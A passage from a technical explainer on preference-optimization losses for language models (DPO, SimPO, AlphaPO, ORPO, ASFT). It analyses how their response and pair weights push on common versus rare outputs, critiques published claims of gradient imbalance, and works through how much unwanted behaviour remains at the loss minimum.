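DiscoPOP's loss has a surprising shape because it rises around $z = 0$. As $z$ increases through a narrow band there, the formula switches from the logistic loss to the exponential loss, which is higher (1 versus 0.69 at $z = 0$). The slope at zero is about $+0.78$, which violates Tang and colleagues' condition that a link must slope downwards at that point. With a reference model, every pair starts at zero, so the first update makes the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely. The loss rises from about $z = -0.12$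 to $z = 0.07$. If noise or the influence of other pairs carries a pair past the upper end of this range, later updates push it in the right direction. A pair that moves left instead settles at the minimum near $z = -0.12$, where the model favors the rejected response more than it did before training.

Zhou and colleagues prove that preference losses need not be convex, so a bump in the curve does not by itself rule out a link. Lu and colleagues suggest that this bump may help by adding randomness or acting as a curriculum. However, the search used only $\beta = 0.05$. In a task that rewarded positive film reviews, training collapsed at $\beta = 2.5$ and above. At $\beta = 0.01$, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, which the researchers think probably happened because it had settled in the dip to the left.

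## How does the contrast function divide the gradient between common and rare outputs?

Both responses in a pair have the same pair weight, but their response weights $a_w$ and $a_l$, which come from the contrast function, can differ by orders of magnitude when one response is common and the other rare. A loss that compares raw probabilities hardly acts on rare responses, while some other losses act on them more strongly than on common ones.

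### Response weights of the log, raw and power contrasts

For a contrast function $s(p)$, the chain rule gives the response weight

$$a = \frac{ds}{d\log p} = p\,s'(p)$$

If the score is $\log p$, then $s'(p) = 1/p$ and the response weight is 1 at every probability. If the score is $p$, then $s'(p) = 1$ and the response weight is $p$.

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, join these two cases in one family. Their loss is SimPO with a power of the probability in place of the logarithm. With $\beta$ moved into the link function, the score and its response weight are

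$$s(y) = \frac{1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}}{\alpha}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}$$

The developer chooses the constant $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the score becomes SimPO's length-normalized log-probability. For one-token responses, $\alpha = -1$ gives the raw probability, up to a constant. The table shows the response weights of the two bad outputs in the four-response example.

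| Contrast | Response weight | C (0.20) | R (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $p^{-0.5}$ | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| Log-probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power, $\alpha = -0.5$ | $p^{0.5}$ | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Raw probability | $p$ | 0.20 | 0.001 |

The raw contrast gives C 200 times the weight of R, but at $\alpha = 0.5$, R gets 14 times the weight of C.

### The net pull on each output

The pull on a response is its response weight times the pair weight. With the logistic link, $\beta = 1$, and a margin that subtracts the reference model's scores, every pair weight starts at 0.5, so the starting pulls are half the numbers in the table.

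Without a reference model, the contrast function also changes the starting margins, and with them the pair weights.

| Contrast | Pair weight, "G over C" | Pull on C | Pair weight, "G over R" | Pull on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.11 | 0.25 | $4 \times 10^{-27}$ | $10^{-25}$ |
| Log-probability | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Power, $\alpha = -0.5$ | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.0053 |
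| Raw probability | 0.38 | 0.076 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |

The contrast that gives R the largest response weight, $\alpha = 0.5$, now produces the smallest gradient on R. R's score there is −61, so the margin between G and R is about 61 and the logistic slope is nearly zero. The gradient on R is largest at $\alpha = -0.5$, but it is still 27 times smaller than the gradient on C at the same $\alpha$.

The effect reverses when a pair prefers the response the model gives less often. For "R over G", the upward pull on R is 31.6 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.0 with the log contrast and 0.0007 with the raw contrast. A positive $\alpha$ therefore helps a developer teach the model a good response it almost never gives, but it also makes a single wrong label more harmful. With the raw contrast, a pair can hardly teach the model a rare response, good or bad. Gupta and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ grows, the gradient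 vanishes for pairs the model already orders correctly and grows without limit for pairs it orders wrongly.

The paper also describes a version with a reference model, which divides $\pi_\theta$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the power instead of subtracting the reference scores. For one-token responses the weight is then $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{-\alpha}$, which starts at 1 for both C and R. This version therefore distinguishes outputs that have become more probable during training from those that have become less probable, rather than common outputs from rare ones.

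### Effects on outputs outside the pair

A pair can also move outputs that it does not contain. For one-token responses, putting the softmax derivatives ($1 - p_k$ for a response's own logit, $-p_k$ for the others) into the general gradient gives the push on each logit:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = w\,\big[\,a_w \mathbf{1}_{k=w} - a_l \mathbf{1}_{k=l} - (a_w - a_l)\,p_k\,\big]$$

$\mathbf{1}_{k=w}$ is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for all others, and $\mathbf{1}_{k=l}$ does the same for the rejected response. With the log contrast, $a_w = a_l = 1$, so the last term is zero and only the logits of the chosen and rejected responses change.

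If the response weights differ, the last term shifts each output's logit in proportion to that output's probability, upwards when the rejected response has the larger weight and downwards when the chosen response does. The next table gives the pushes for "G over R", in units of the pair weight.

| Contrast | G | C | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $\alpha = 0.5$ | +22.5 | +6.1 | +3.0 | −31.6 |
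| Log-probability | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Power, $\alpha = -0.5$ | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Raw probability | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.002 |

The raw contrast pushes C down about 80 times as hard as R, even though R is the output labeled bad and C is not in the pair. The step therefore makes R more probable relative to C. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the pair raises C's logit. C still becomes less probable because G's logit rises more, but it becomes more probable relative to the harmless output N.

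The extra term can lower the probability of the chosen response. For the pair "N over R" at $\alpha = 0.5$, the push on R is so much larger than the push on N that G, the most common output, gains the most probability and N loses some. With the log contrast, a chosen one-token response in a single softmax always gains probability.

Longer responses use one softmax per token. If both responses open with the same words, the push on those words is proportional to $a_w - a_l$, so it is zero under the log contrast. At the first token where the responses differ, the two-logit result above applies. After that token, the responses have different contexts, so their pushes don't cancel under any contrast. A rejected token with probability $p$ gets a downward push of $w\,a_l(1-p)$, and every alternative at that step gets an upward push in proportion to its probability. DPO therefore also pushes on tokens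 outside the pair in real text, even though its response weights are equal.

### What length normalization does to long responses

SimPO and AlphaPO both divide by response length, so their response weights contain the factor $1/|y|$. Each token in a 200-token response therefore counts half as much as a token in a 100-token response, whereas under DPO they count equally.

SimPO uses a larger $\beta$, which makes up for the smaller weights. In the tuned runs of Gupta and colleagues, $\beta$ was 0.01 for DPO and 2.5 or 10 for SimPO. Divided by the length of a 200-token response, SimPO's values are 0.0125 or 0.05 per unit of log-probability, much closer to DPO's 0.01.

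Length normalization gives the two responses in a pair unequal weights whenever their lengths differ. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Each rejected token then counts twice as much as each chosen token, so the loss lowers the probability of any opening the two responses share. If the chosen response is shorter, the loss raises that probability.

The power contrast would be unusable on long text without this normalization. Take two responses of 100 tokens, one with a probability of 0.9 for every token and the other with 0.5, and set $\alpha = 0.25$. Without normalization, the first response has a weight of about 14 and the second about 34 million. With it, the weights are 1.03/100 and 1.19/100, so the less probable response gets only 16% more weight, a much smaller difference than in the one-token example.

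Length normalization also changes which responses count as rare. A model may almost never begin an insult, but once it does, each following word can be quite predictable. If the first token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 99 has a probability of 0.9, the average per-token probability is still 0.84. At $\alpha = 0.25$, this response has a weight of 1.04, almost the same as a response the model begins readily. Under a length-normalized power contrast, how rare the behavior is as a whole therefore hardly affects how strongly training acts on it.

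### Does DPO lower rejected responses faster than it raises chosen ones?

A common criticism of DPO is that it teaches a model to avoid bad responses much faster than it teaches the model to give good ones. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, derived this from the loss without running experiments. They write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the ratios of policy to reference probability of the chosen and rejected responses, and differentiate the loss with respect to each:

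$$\left|\frac{\partial L/\partial x_1}{\partial L/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

As training raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, this ratio falls below 1, so they conclude that the loss acts more strongly on the rejected response. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same result for the probabilities themselves and adds that, for $\beta$ below 1, the slope for the rejected response goes to infinity as its probability approaches zero. *InfoPO* (2025) also claims that the gradient explodes, and *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on the ratio.

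These derivatives treat the probabilities as if training could set them directly. Training adjusts the model's parameters, so the derivative has to be carried one step further:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_l}\,\nabla_\theta p_l = \frac{w}{p_l}\cdot p_l\,\nabla_\theta \log p_l = w\,\nabla_\theta \log p_l$$

The factor $1/p_l$, which causes both the imbalance and the explosion, cancels in the gradient with respect to the logits. In the one-token case, the loss pushes the two logits equally in opposite directions. The push from a rare token cannot explode, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits never has a length above $\sqrt{2}$. The same correction applies to SimPO. Yan and colleagues find that as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, SimPO's slope with respect to that probability goes to infinity if $\beta$ is smaller than the response's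 length and to zero if it is larger. The slope with respect to log-probability goes to zero in both cases.

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, accept that DPO is balanced in log-probability and locate the imbalance in probability space. In their example, the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the slope for the rejected response is five times as large. But for one-token responses, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the two probabilities by

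$$\Delta p_w = \eta w\,p_w(1 - p_w + p_l), \qquad \Delta p_l = -\eta w\,p_l(1 + p_w - p_l)$$

The chosen response gains $0.092\,\eta w$ and the rejected one loses $0.022\,\eta w$, so the chosen response moves about four times as far in absolute terms, the opposite of what one would expect from the slopes. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same rule for many pairs at once, with each change in probability proportional to the response's own probability. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the rule to networks with shared parameters, where the change also depends on how much the two responses' gradients overlap.

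A weaker version of the claim holds for relative change. Dividing each change by the response's own probability gives the rate at which its log-probability changes. The chosen log-probability rises at a rate of $1 - (p_w - p_l)$ and the rejected one falls at a rate of $1 + (p_w - p_l)$, so the rejected one moves faster whenever the chosen response is more probable. For "G over C" the rates are 0.5 and 1.5. For "N over C", where the rejected response is more common, they are 1.10 and 0.90, and the chosen one moves faster. In long text, the push of $1-p$ on each token has a similar effect, because it is small for tokens that already have a high probability. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues derive this token-level formula and conclude that the gradients from the two responses are on the same scale.

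Their measurements allow a rough test. They trained two Baichuan2 models with DPO on mathematics problems and varied the source of the responses. The table shows how the average log-probability per token changed. The 33B model generated the "own" responses, and the 13B model was trained on the same data.

| Chosen | Rejected | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
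| Own | Own | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset solution | Own | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Own | Qwen model | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen model | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The rejected responses changed more in seven of the eight comparisons. In the exception, the 33B model initially assigned much lower probability to the dataset solutions than to its own rejected answers, and the relative rule predicts that the chosen response will rise faster in that case. However, the 13B model started with a similar gap, and its rejected responses still fell six times as far as the chosen ones rose, so the rule is only part of the explanation. It also doesn't explain the first row, where both responses lost probability. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is the subject of *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Under the log contrast,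 it requires some overlap between the two responses' gradients.

### Losses that rebalance the two responses

AdaDPO is one of several methods that change the response weights to correct the supposed imbalance. It multiplies the chosen response's weight by $p_w/p_l$, which it treats as a constant during differentiation, and leaves the rejected response's weight at 1. The weights are then in the ratio $p_w : p_l$, exactly as in the raw-probability contrast, but AdaDPO strengthens the chosen side instead of weakening the rejected one. The version that Chen and colleagues trained is much milder because it uses per-token probabilities relative to the reference model and caps the multiplier at 2.

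On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AdaDPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and a higher raw win rate in 9. Its best length-adjusted win rate was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored slightly higher, 42.9% to 41.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals. If ordinary DPO had a severe imbalance, correcting it could produce a larger gain than this, although AdaDPO's cap also limits how much of the imbalance it can correct.

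Other methods weaken the push on the rejected response. The simplest, which Yan and colleagues call Flex-DPO, gives the two responses different values of $\beta$. With 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, the share of fully correct solutions on their mathematics test rose from 29.9% to 30.1%. On a poetry task, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ to about 0.08 improved the poems, but lowering it further made them worse.

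Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replace the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, $\lambda \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The rejected response's weight becomes

$$a_l = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the response weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 once the rejected response is a tenth as probable as under the reference model. The paper justifies the method with the $1/p$ factor, which the chain rule removes, but the loss does change the response weight. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 27.2 with this loss and 25.3 with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 and 72.7, respectively. Each result comes from a single training run.

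The gate in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) depends on the rejected response's current probability instead of how much that probability has changed since training began. In one version, the weight on the rejected response is one half when its average per-token probability is 0.10, and falls towards 0.007 as the probability drops further. In a small Pythia model trained on dialogue, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9, while the gated loss raised it by 1.2. Reducing the push on rare rejected responses thus protected the chosen ones in this test, but the margin between the two grew by 8.5, compared with 14.5 under DPO.

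### AlphaPO's lemma and experiments

Gupta and colleagues state that a reward shape favors likelihood displacement when the slope of the score with respect to probability falls as the probability rises. The slope of their score is proportional to $\pi^{-(\alpha/|y|+1)}$, so this happens if and only if $\alpha \ge -|y|$. The same difference in probability then produces a larger difference in score at low probabilities. Under the log contrast, for example, going from 0.10 to 0.15 adds about 0.40 to the score, while going from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 0.08. They infer that training will tend to move both responses towards low probabilities.

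Almost every practical value of $\alpha$ meets this condition, including SimPO's $\alpha = 0$, so the lemma is of little use for choosing among them. It also relies on the derivative with respect to probability, whereas the update is governed by the response weight, which falls as probability rises only when $\alpha$ is above zero.

A second result in the same work is more informative because the probabilities cancel from it. In terms of response weights, a small step on one pair does not lower the chosen response's probability if

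$$\frac{a_w}{a_l} \ge \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \rVert^2}$$

The right-hand side measures how strongly pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. A positive $\alpha$ raises the left-hand side for pairs where the chosen response has the lower per-token probability, and lowers it for pairs already in the right order. A positive $\alpha$ therefore protects the chosen response mainly early in training, when many pairs are still in the wrong order.

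They trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B for one epoch with values of $\alpha$ from −2 to 2. In the first tenth of the epoch, the chosen responses became more probable for every value above −2. Over the whole run, the margin and the chosen probability changed most when $\alpha$ was near zero and least at the two extremes, consistent with the gradients vanishing for correctly ordered pairs. Slightly positive values of $\alpha$ gave the best win rates. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, with the separate ranking model that labeled the pairs.

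| Model | Ranking model | Best $\alpha$ | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | PairRM | 0.25 | 22.0 | 29.7 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | PairRM | 0.25 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM | 0.25 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 0.1 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 74.1 |

Part of AlphaPO's gain over SimPO may come from settings other than $\alpha$. The AlphaPO runs on Mistral used a higher learning rate, and the first Llama run used a larger offset $\gamma$. The two losses shared every setting except $\alpha$ only on Gemma, where the gain was 0.4 points but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 59.0% to 57.7%. The earlier method f-DPO, which applies the same kind of power contrast with a reference model but without length normalization, worked best at $\alpha = 0$, where it is ordinary DPO.

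Win rates do not measure whether a particular unwanted behavior became less frequent. The closest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. AlphaPO scored 61.4% to SimPO's 60.8% with Llama 3, and 71.3% to SimPO's 70.6% with Mistral.

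## What changes when odds replace probabilities?

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and 0.9 gives odds of 9. For small probabilities the two are almost equal (0.001 gives odds of 0.001001), but the odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A loss that compares log-odds therefore weights rare outputs almost exactly as a log-probability loss does, but weights common ones differently.

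ORPO is the best-known loss of this kind. Developers usually fine-tune a model on good responses first and apply a preference loss afterwards, and Hong and colleagues wanted to do both at once. In a pilot run, they trained a 350-million-parameter OPT model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic HH. The rejected responses became more probable too, because both kinds are dialogue and the supervised loss has no term that penalizes the bad ones. ORPO adds such a term:

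$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_w - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - \log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

$P_w$ and $P_l$ are the length-normalized probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference term.

### The response weight

For a one-token response, $P$ is the ordinary probability $p$. The contrast function and its response weight are

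$$s = \log p - \log(1-p), \qquad a = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

The first part of the score is the same as DPO's. The second part comes from unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make certain undesirable tokens less probable, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues. The slope of this second part is $p/(1-p)$, which equals the odds, so it acts mainly on common outputs.

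| Response | Probability | Slope of $\log p$ | Slope of $-\log(1-p)$ | Response weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.70 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| N | 0.099 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| R | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

Hong and colleagues derive the same factor, $1/(1-P)$, which is close to its minimum of 1 when $P$ is near zero and rises with $P$. They reverse this relationship in writing that the denominator $1-P$ "amplifies the gradients" when the likelihood is low. They describe it correctly in the next sentence, where the model adapts faster to chosen responses as their likelihood increases, and in their appendix, where the factor appears as one plus the odds.

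Although the response weight has no upper limit, its effect on the logits does. The softmax factor of $1-p$ on a token's own logit exactly cancels the factor $1/(1-p)$. For a pair of one-token responses with pair weight $w$, the pushes on the two logits are

$$\text{chosen: } +w\left(1 + \frac{p_w}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad \text{rejected: } -w\left(1 + \frac{p_l}{1-p_w}\right)$$

Since $p_w + p_l$ cannot exceed 1, both pushes lie between $w$ and $2w$ in size. With the log contrast, both are exactly $w$, so for a given pair weight, odds can at most double the push on either response.

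Using odds also changes the logits of outputs outside the pair, as does any contrast with unequal response weights. "G over R" lowers C's logit by $0.47w$, nearly half as much as it lowers R's, and "N over C" raises G's logit by about $0.10w$.

### Odds or the missing reference model?

In the four-response example, ORPO's preference term acts far more strongly on the common bad output, C, than on the rare one, R. The odds ratio between G and C is 9.33, which gives a pair weight of $1/(1+9.33) = 0.097$. Multiplying by C's response weight of 1.25 gives a pull of 0.121. The odds ratio between G and R is 2,331, so the pull on R is only 0.0004.

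Replacing probabilities with odds accounts for little of this gap. The next table varies the contrast and the reference model separately, with a logistic link and $\beta = 1$. The second row shows a hypothetical loss, included only for comparison.

| Contrast | Reference model | Pull on C | Pull on R | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Log-odds | yes | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
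| Log-probability | no | 0.222 | 0.0014 | 156 |
| Log-odds (ORPO) | no | 0.121 | 0.0004 | 282 |

Removing the reference model is enough to make the pull on C 156 times the pull on R, as shown earlier, and using odds multiplies that ratio by a further 1.8. Odds also reduce the pull on C itself, from 0.222 to 0.121, because the margin between G and C is 2.23 in log-odds, compared with 1.25 in log-probability, and the logistic loss is flatter at the larger margin. The pull on R falls by a larger factor, so ORPO concentrates on C only relative to R.

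The scale of the margin also matters. Gorbatovski and colleagues put a scaling factor $\beta$ inside the sigmoid. When $\beta$ is 0.1, even an odds ratio of 2,331 produces a margin of only 0.78, so the pulls on C and R differ by a factor of about 1.8. In their tuning runs on general instructions and summaries, ORPO worked best with $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.7. On mathematics problems the best values were 0.001 and 0.005, at which the pair weight is nearly the same for every pair.

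### Why the difference depends on length normalization

Without length normalization, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference for long responses unless they were nearly deterministic. For a 100-token response with probability 0.9 per token, the log-odds and the log-probability differ by only 0.00003, and the response weight is 1.00003. With probability 0.99 per token, the total probability is 0.37 and the weight is 1.6.

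ORPO uses the per-token average instead, so the first response has $P = 0.9$ and the factor $1/(1-P)$ is 10. Dividing by the length, as in SimPO, gives the response a weight of 0.1 per unit of summed log-probability. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ to mean that the model is $k$ times as likely to generate a response as not to. This interpretation fails after normalization, because the odds here are 9 but the model produces this exact text only about once in 38,000 attempts.

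As with the power contrast, this changes what counts as common. Consider three rejected responses of 100 tokens:

| Rejected response | $P$ | $1/(1-P)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 10 |
| First token 0.001, the rest 0.9 | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| Every token has probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |

The second is the earlier example of an insult that the model almost never begins. The third could be one of many wordings of a mistake that the model makes all the time. ORPO gives the insult three times the response weight of the mistake. On long text, the factor thus gives more weight to responses with predictable wording, whether or not the behavior they show is frequent.

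Normalization also removes most of the imbalance between C and R. If the chosen response has a per-token probability of 0.9, the pair weight is 0.5 against the first rejected response and 0.37 against the second. The pulls on the two rejected responses differ by a factor of 2.2, even though the model begins the second 900 times less often. The 282-fold gap applies to one-token responses, or to behavior that a single token decides when the training pairs isolate that token.

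Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, connect ORPO directly to SimPO. They prove that when $P_w \ge P_l$,

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - \log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right) \le -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log P_w - \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

The right-hand side is SimPO's loss without its offset and with $\beta = 1/(1-P_l)$. The inequality holds because both margins are zero when $P_w = P_l$, and as $P_w rises$ with $P_l$ fixed, the log-odds margin grows at least as fast as SimPO's. Its slope with respect to $\log P_w$ is $1/(1-P_w)$, which is at least SimPO's slope of $1/(1-P_l)$. The two losses are close when $P_w$ and $P_l$ are close.

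As $P_l$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, this implied $\beta$ rises from 2.5 to 10. Gupta and colleagues arrived at the same two values by tuning SimPO. Using odds therefore sets the scale automatically, whereas SimPO users must choose it. In ORPO the scale also shrinks as the rejected response loses probability, falling to 1.4 at $P_l = 0.3$.

### The argument that odds are gentler

Hong and colleagues prefer odds ratios because they expect probability ratios to suppress rejected responses too much. To support this, they drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and treated each pair as the probabilities of two responses. They then compared the distributions of the log-odds difference and the log-probability difference, with the latter multiplied by $\beta = 0.2$ or $\beta = 1.0$. The log-odds differences were spread more widely. The exact standard deviations are 2.57 for the log-odds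 difference, 1.41 for the log-probability difference at $\beta = 1.0$, and 0.28 at $\beta = 0.2$.

*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* argues that a logistic loss pushes for a large margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and that reaching it takes a more extreme contrast with log-probabilities than with log-odds, because their differences span a narrower range. Suppose the chosen response has $P = 0.9$ and the margin must reach 3. The probability of the rejected response has to fall to 0.045 with log-probabilities, but only to 0.31 with log-odds. The paper considers this milder suppression important when preference training and supervised training happen together, because the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text it is learning.

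The simulation mostly shows a difference of scale, though. Multiplying the log-probability difference by 1.8 gives it the same spread as the log-odds difference, and SimPO's usual $\beta$ of 2.5 or more makes its spread wider. The $\beta$ of 0.2 is close to typical DPO settings, but DPO multiplies $\beta$ by log-probabilities summed over all tokens, while the simulated numbers correspond to per-token averages. Over 100 tokens, a difference of 0.15 per token gives DPO a margin of 15 before multiplying by $\beta$ and 3 after.

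A training comparison on UltraFeedback agrees with the simulation. The probability ratio quickly drove the log-probability of rejected responses below −4, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit. Because both versions used the same settings, this comparison, like the simulation, does not distinguish the effect of the odds' shape from that of their larger scale.

### How much the supervised term contributes

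The supervised term acts only on the chosen response. In the general analysis by Yuan and colleagues, such a term increases the chosen response's total weight but not the rejected response's, which makes the chosen response more likely to gain probability. At $\lambda = 0.1$, for "G over C", the total weight is 1.03 on G and 0.012 on C.

C still loses probability in the example, mainly because it competes with G. Raising $\log p_G$ lowers C's logit by 0.20, and the preference term lowers it by only another 0.016. This competition lowers the logits of common responses most, whether they are good or bad, so it also lowers the neutral response N's logit by 0.099 but barely changes R's.

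In a real network, shared parameters can outweigh the competition, as the OPT pilot showed. Hong and colleagues therefore tested how large $\lambda$ must be, training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values:

| $\lambda$ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more probable | no decrease |
| 0.5 | more probable | less probable |
| 1.0 | less probable | less probable, by a larger amount |

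At the lowest value, the preference term did not make the unwanted responses any less probable. It only helped the chosen responses become slightly more probable than the unwanted ones. Hong and colleagues used this value for their main Mistral models, and it is the default in the *ORPO Trainer* in Hugging Face's widely used training library. The library calls the setting `beta`, but it multiplies the whole preference term and is unrelated to the $\beta$ inside the sigmoid. The default may therefore not work for a developer who wants to suppress a behavior with ORPO.

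The right value of $\lambda$ also varies with the model and data. When Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M on Anthropic HH with $\lambda = 1.0$, the rejected responses became less probable, and the chosen ones gained about as much probability as under supervised training alone.

### ASFT and the upper bound

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, keep the log-odds but drop the comparison between responses. Their loss, aligned supervised fine-tuning, is pointwise, meaning that it scores each response separately. Its preference term is $-\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two log-odds. Because the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability, this simplifies to

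$$L_{\text{point}} = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l)$$

The first term is ordinary supervised training, and the second is unlikelihood training. Like ORPO, ASFT adds another supervised term, so the full loss is $-(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda\log(1-P_l)$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues work out how the two losses are related. Write $A = P_w(1-P_l)$ and $B = P_l(1-P_w)$. The odds ratio is $A/B$, and $\sigma(\log(A/B)) = A/(A+B)$, so ORPO's preference term is

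$$-\log\frac{A}{A+B} = -\log A + \log(A+B) = L_{\text{point}} + \log(A+B)$$

$A+B$ is the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities $P_w$ and $P_l$ occurs. It cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues state the bound for $P_w + P_l \le 1$, but it holds without that condition. For "G over C", $A = 0.56$ and $B = 0.06$, so the pointwise term is 0.58 and ORPO's is 0.10.

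A low ASFT loss therefore guarantees a low ORPO loss, but the reverse is false. If $P_w = 0.01$ and $P_l = 0.0001$, ORPO's preference term is only about 0.01 because the chosen response is much more probable than the rejected one. ASFT's pointwise term is 4.6 because the chosen response is still improbable. Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that the supervised term partly duplicates the $-\log P_w$ already in both preference terms, which is one reason they move supervised training into a separate stage.

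Wang and colleagues argue that their loss treats the two responses evenly. They compare its derivatives with respect to probability, $-1/P_w$ and $1/(1-P_l)$, whose sizes approach each other as $P_w$ nears 1 and $P_l$ nears 0. As with the similar argument about DPO, the result changes when the chain rule is used to get derivatives with respect to log-probability. The pull on the chosen response is then always 1, while the pull on the rejected response is $P_l/(1-P_l)$, which goes to zero as $P_l$ does. In the four-response example, the pull on a rejected response is 0.25 for C and 0.001 for R, whatever response they are paired with. ORPO, by contrast, can still push hard on a rare rejected response if the chosen one is even rarer.

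ASFT depends on length normalization even more than ORPO does. For the 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token, the unlikelihood slope is 9 with the normalized probability and 0.00003 with the total probability. With the total probability, the loss would amount to supervised training on the chosen response, with practically no direct pressure against the rejected one.

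## How much of an unwanted behavior is left when the loss is fully minimized?

Pair weights and response weights describe only a single training step. For several losses, an exact formula gives the end point, where the loss is fully minimized. Real training usually stops before that point, so the formula describes the direction in which a model changes better than it describes the model's final state.

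### Common and rare behaviors shrink by the same factor

The best policy under the RLHF objective behind DPO multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that in the four-response example C and R both have a reward 2 below that of G and N. With a gap of 2, raters choose the better response 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the probabilities of C and R by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, and divides all four probabilities by 0.803.

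| Response | Reference model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.70 | 0.872 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.0046 |
| N | 0.099 | 0.123 |
| R | 0.001 | 0.000023 |

Both bad outputs become about 44 times less probable. In a million answers, the model would give C about 4,600 times instead of 200,000, and R about 23 times instead of 1,000. This factor depends on the reward gap and $\beta$, not on how common the output was. If a behavior has many wordings, all with the same low reward, the probability of each wording falls by the same factor of 44, and so does the probability of the behavior as a whole.

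Neither output reaches zero probability, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward, but a smaller $\beta$ can make both probabilities tiny. C falls below one in a million when $\beta$ is lowered to about 0.16, and R does so at about 0.28.

### What happens when raters always agree

This solution assumes a finite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to handle the case where this assumption fails. If every rater prefers one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite gap. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability for any value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect on that probability.

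The same result follows from the loss for a single pair. Let raters prefer the first response in a share $p$ of comparisons. The average loss is $p\,\ell(z) + (1-p)\,\ell(-z)$, where $z = \beta m$ is the scaled margin, and each link has its minimum at a different $z$:

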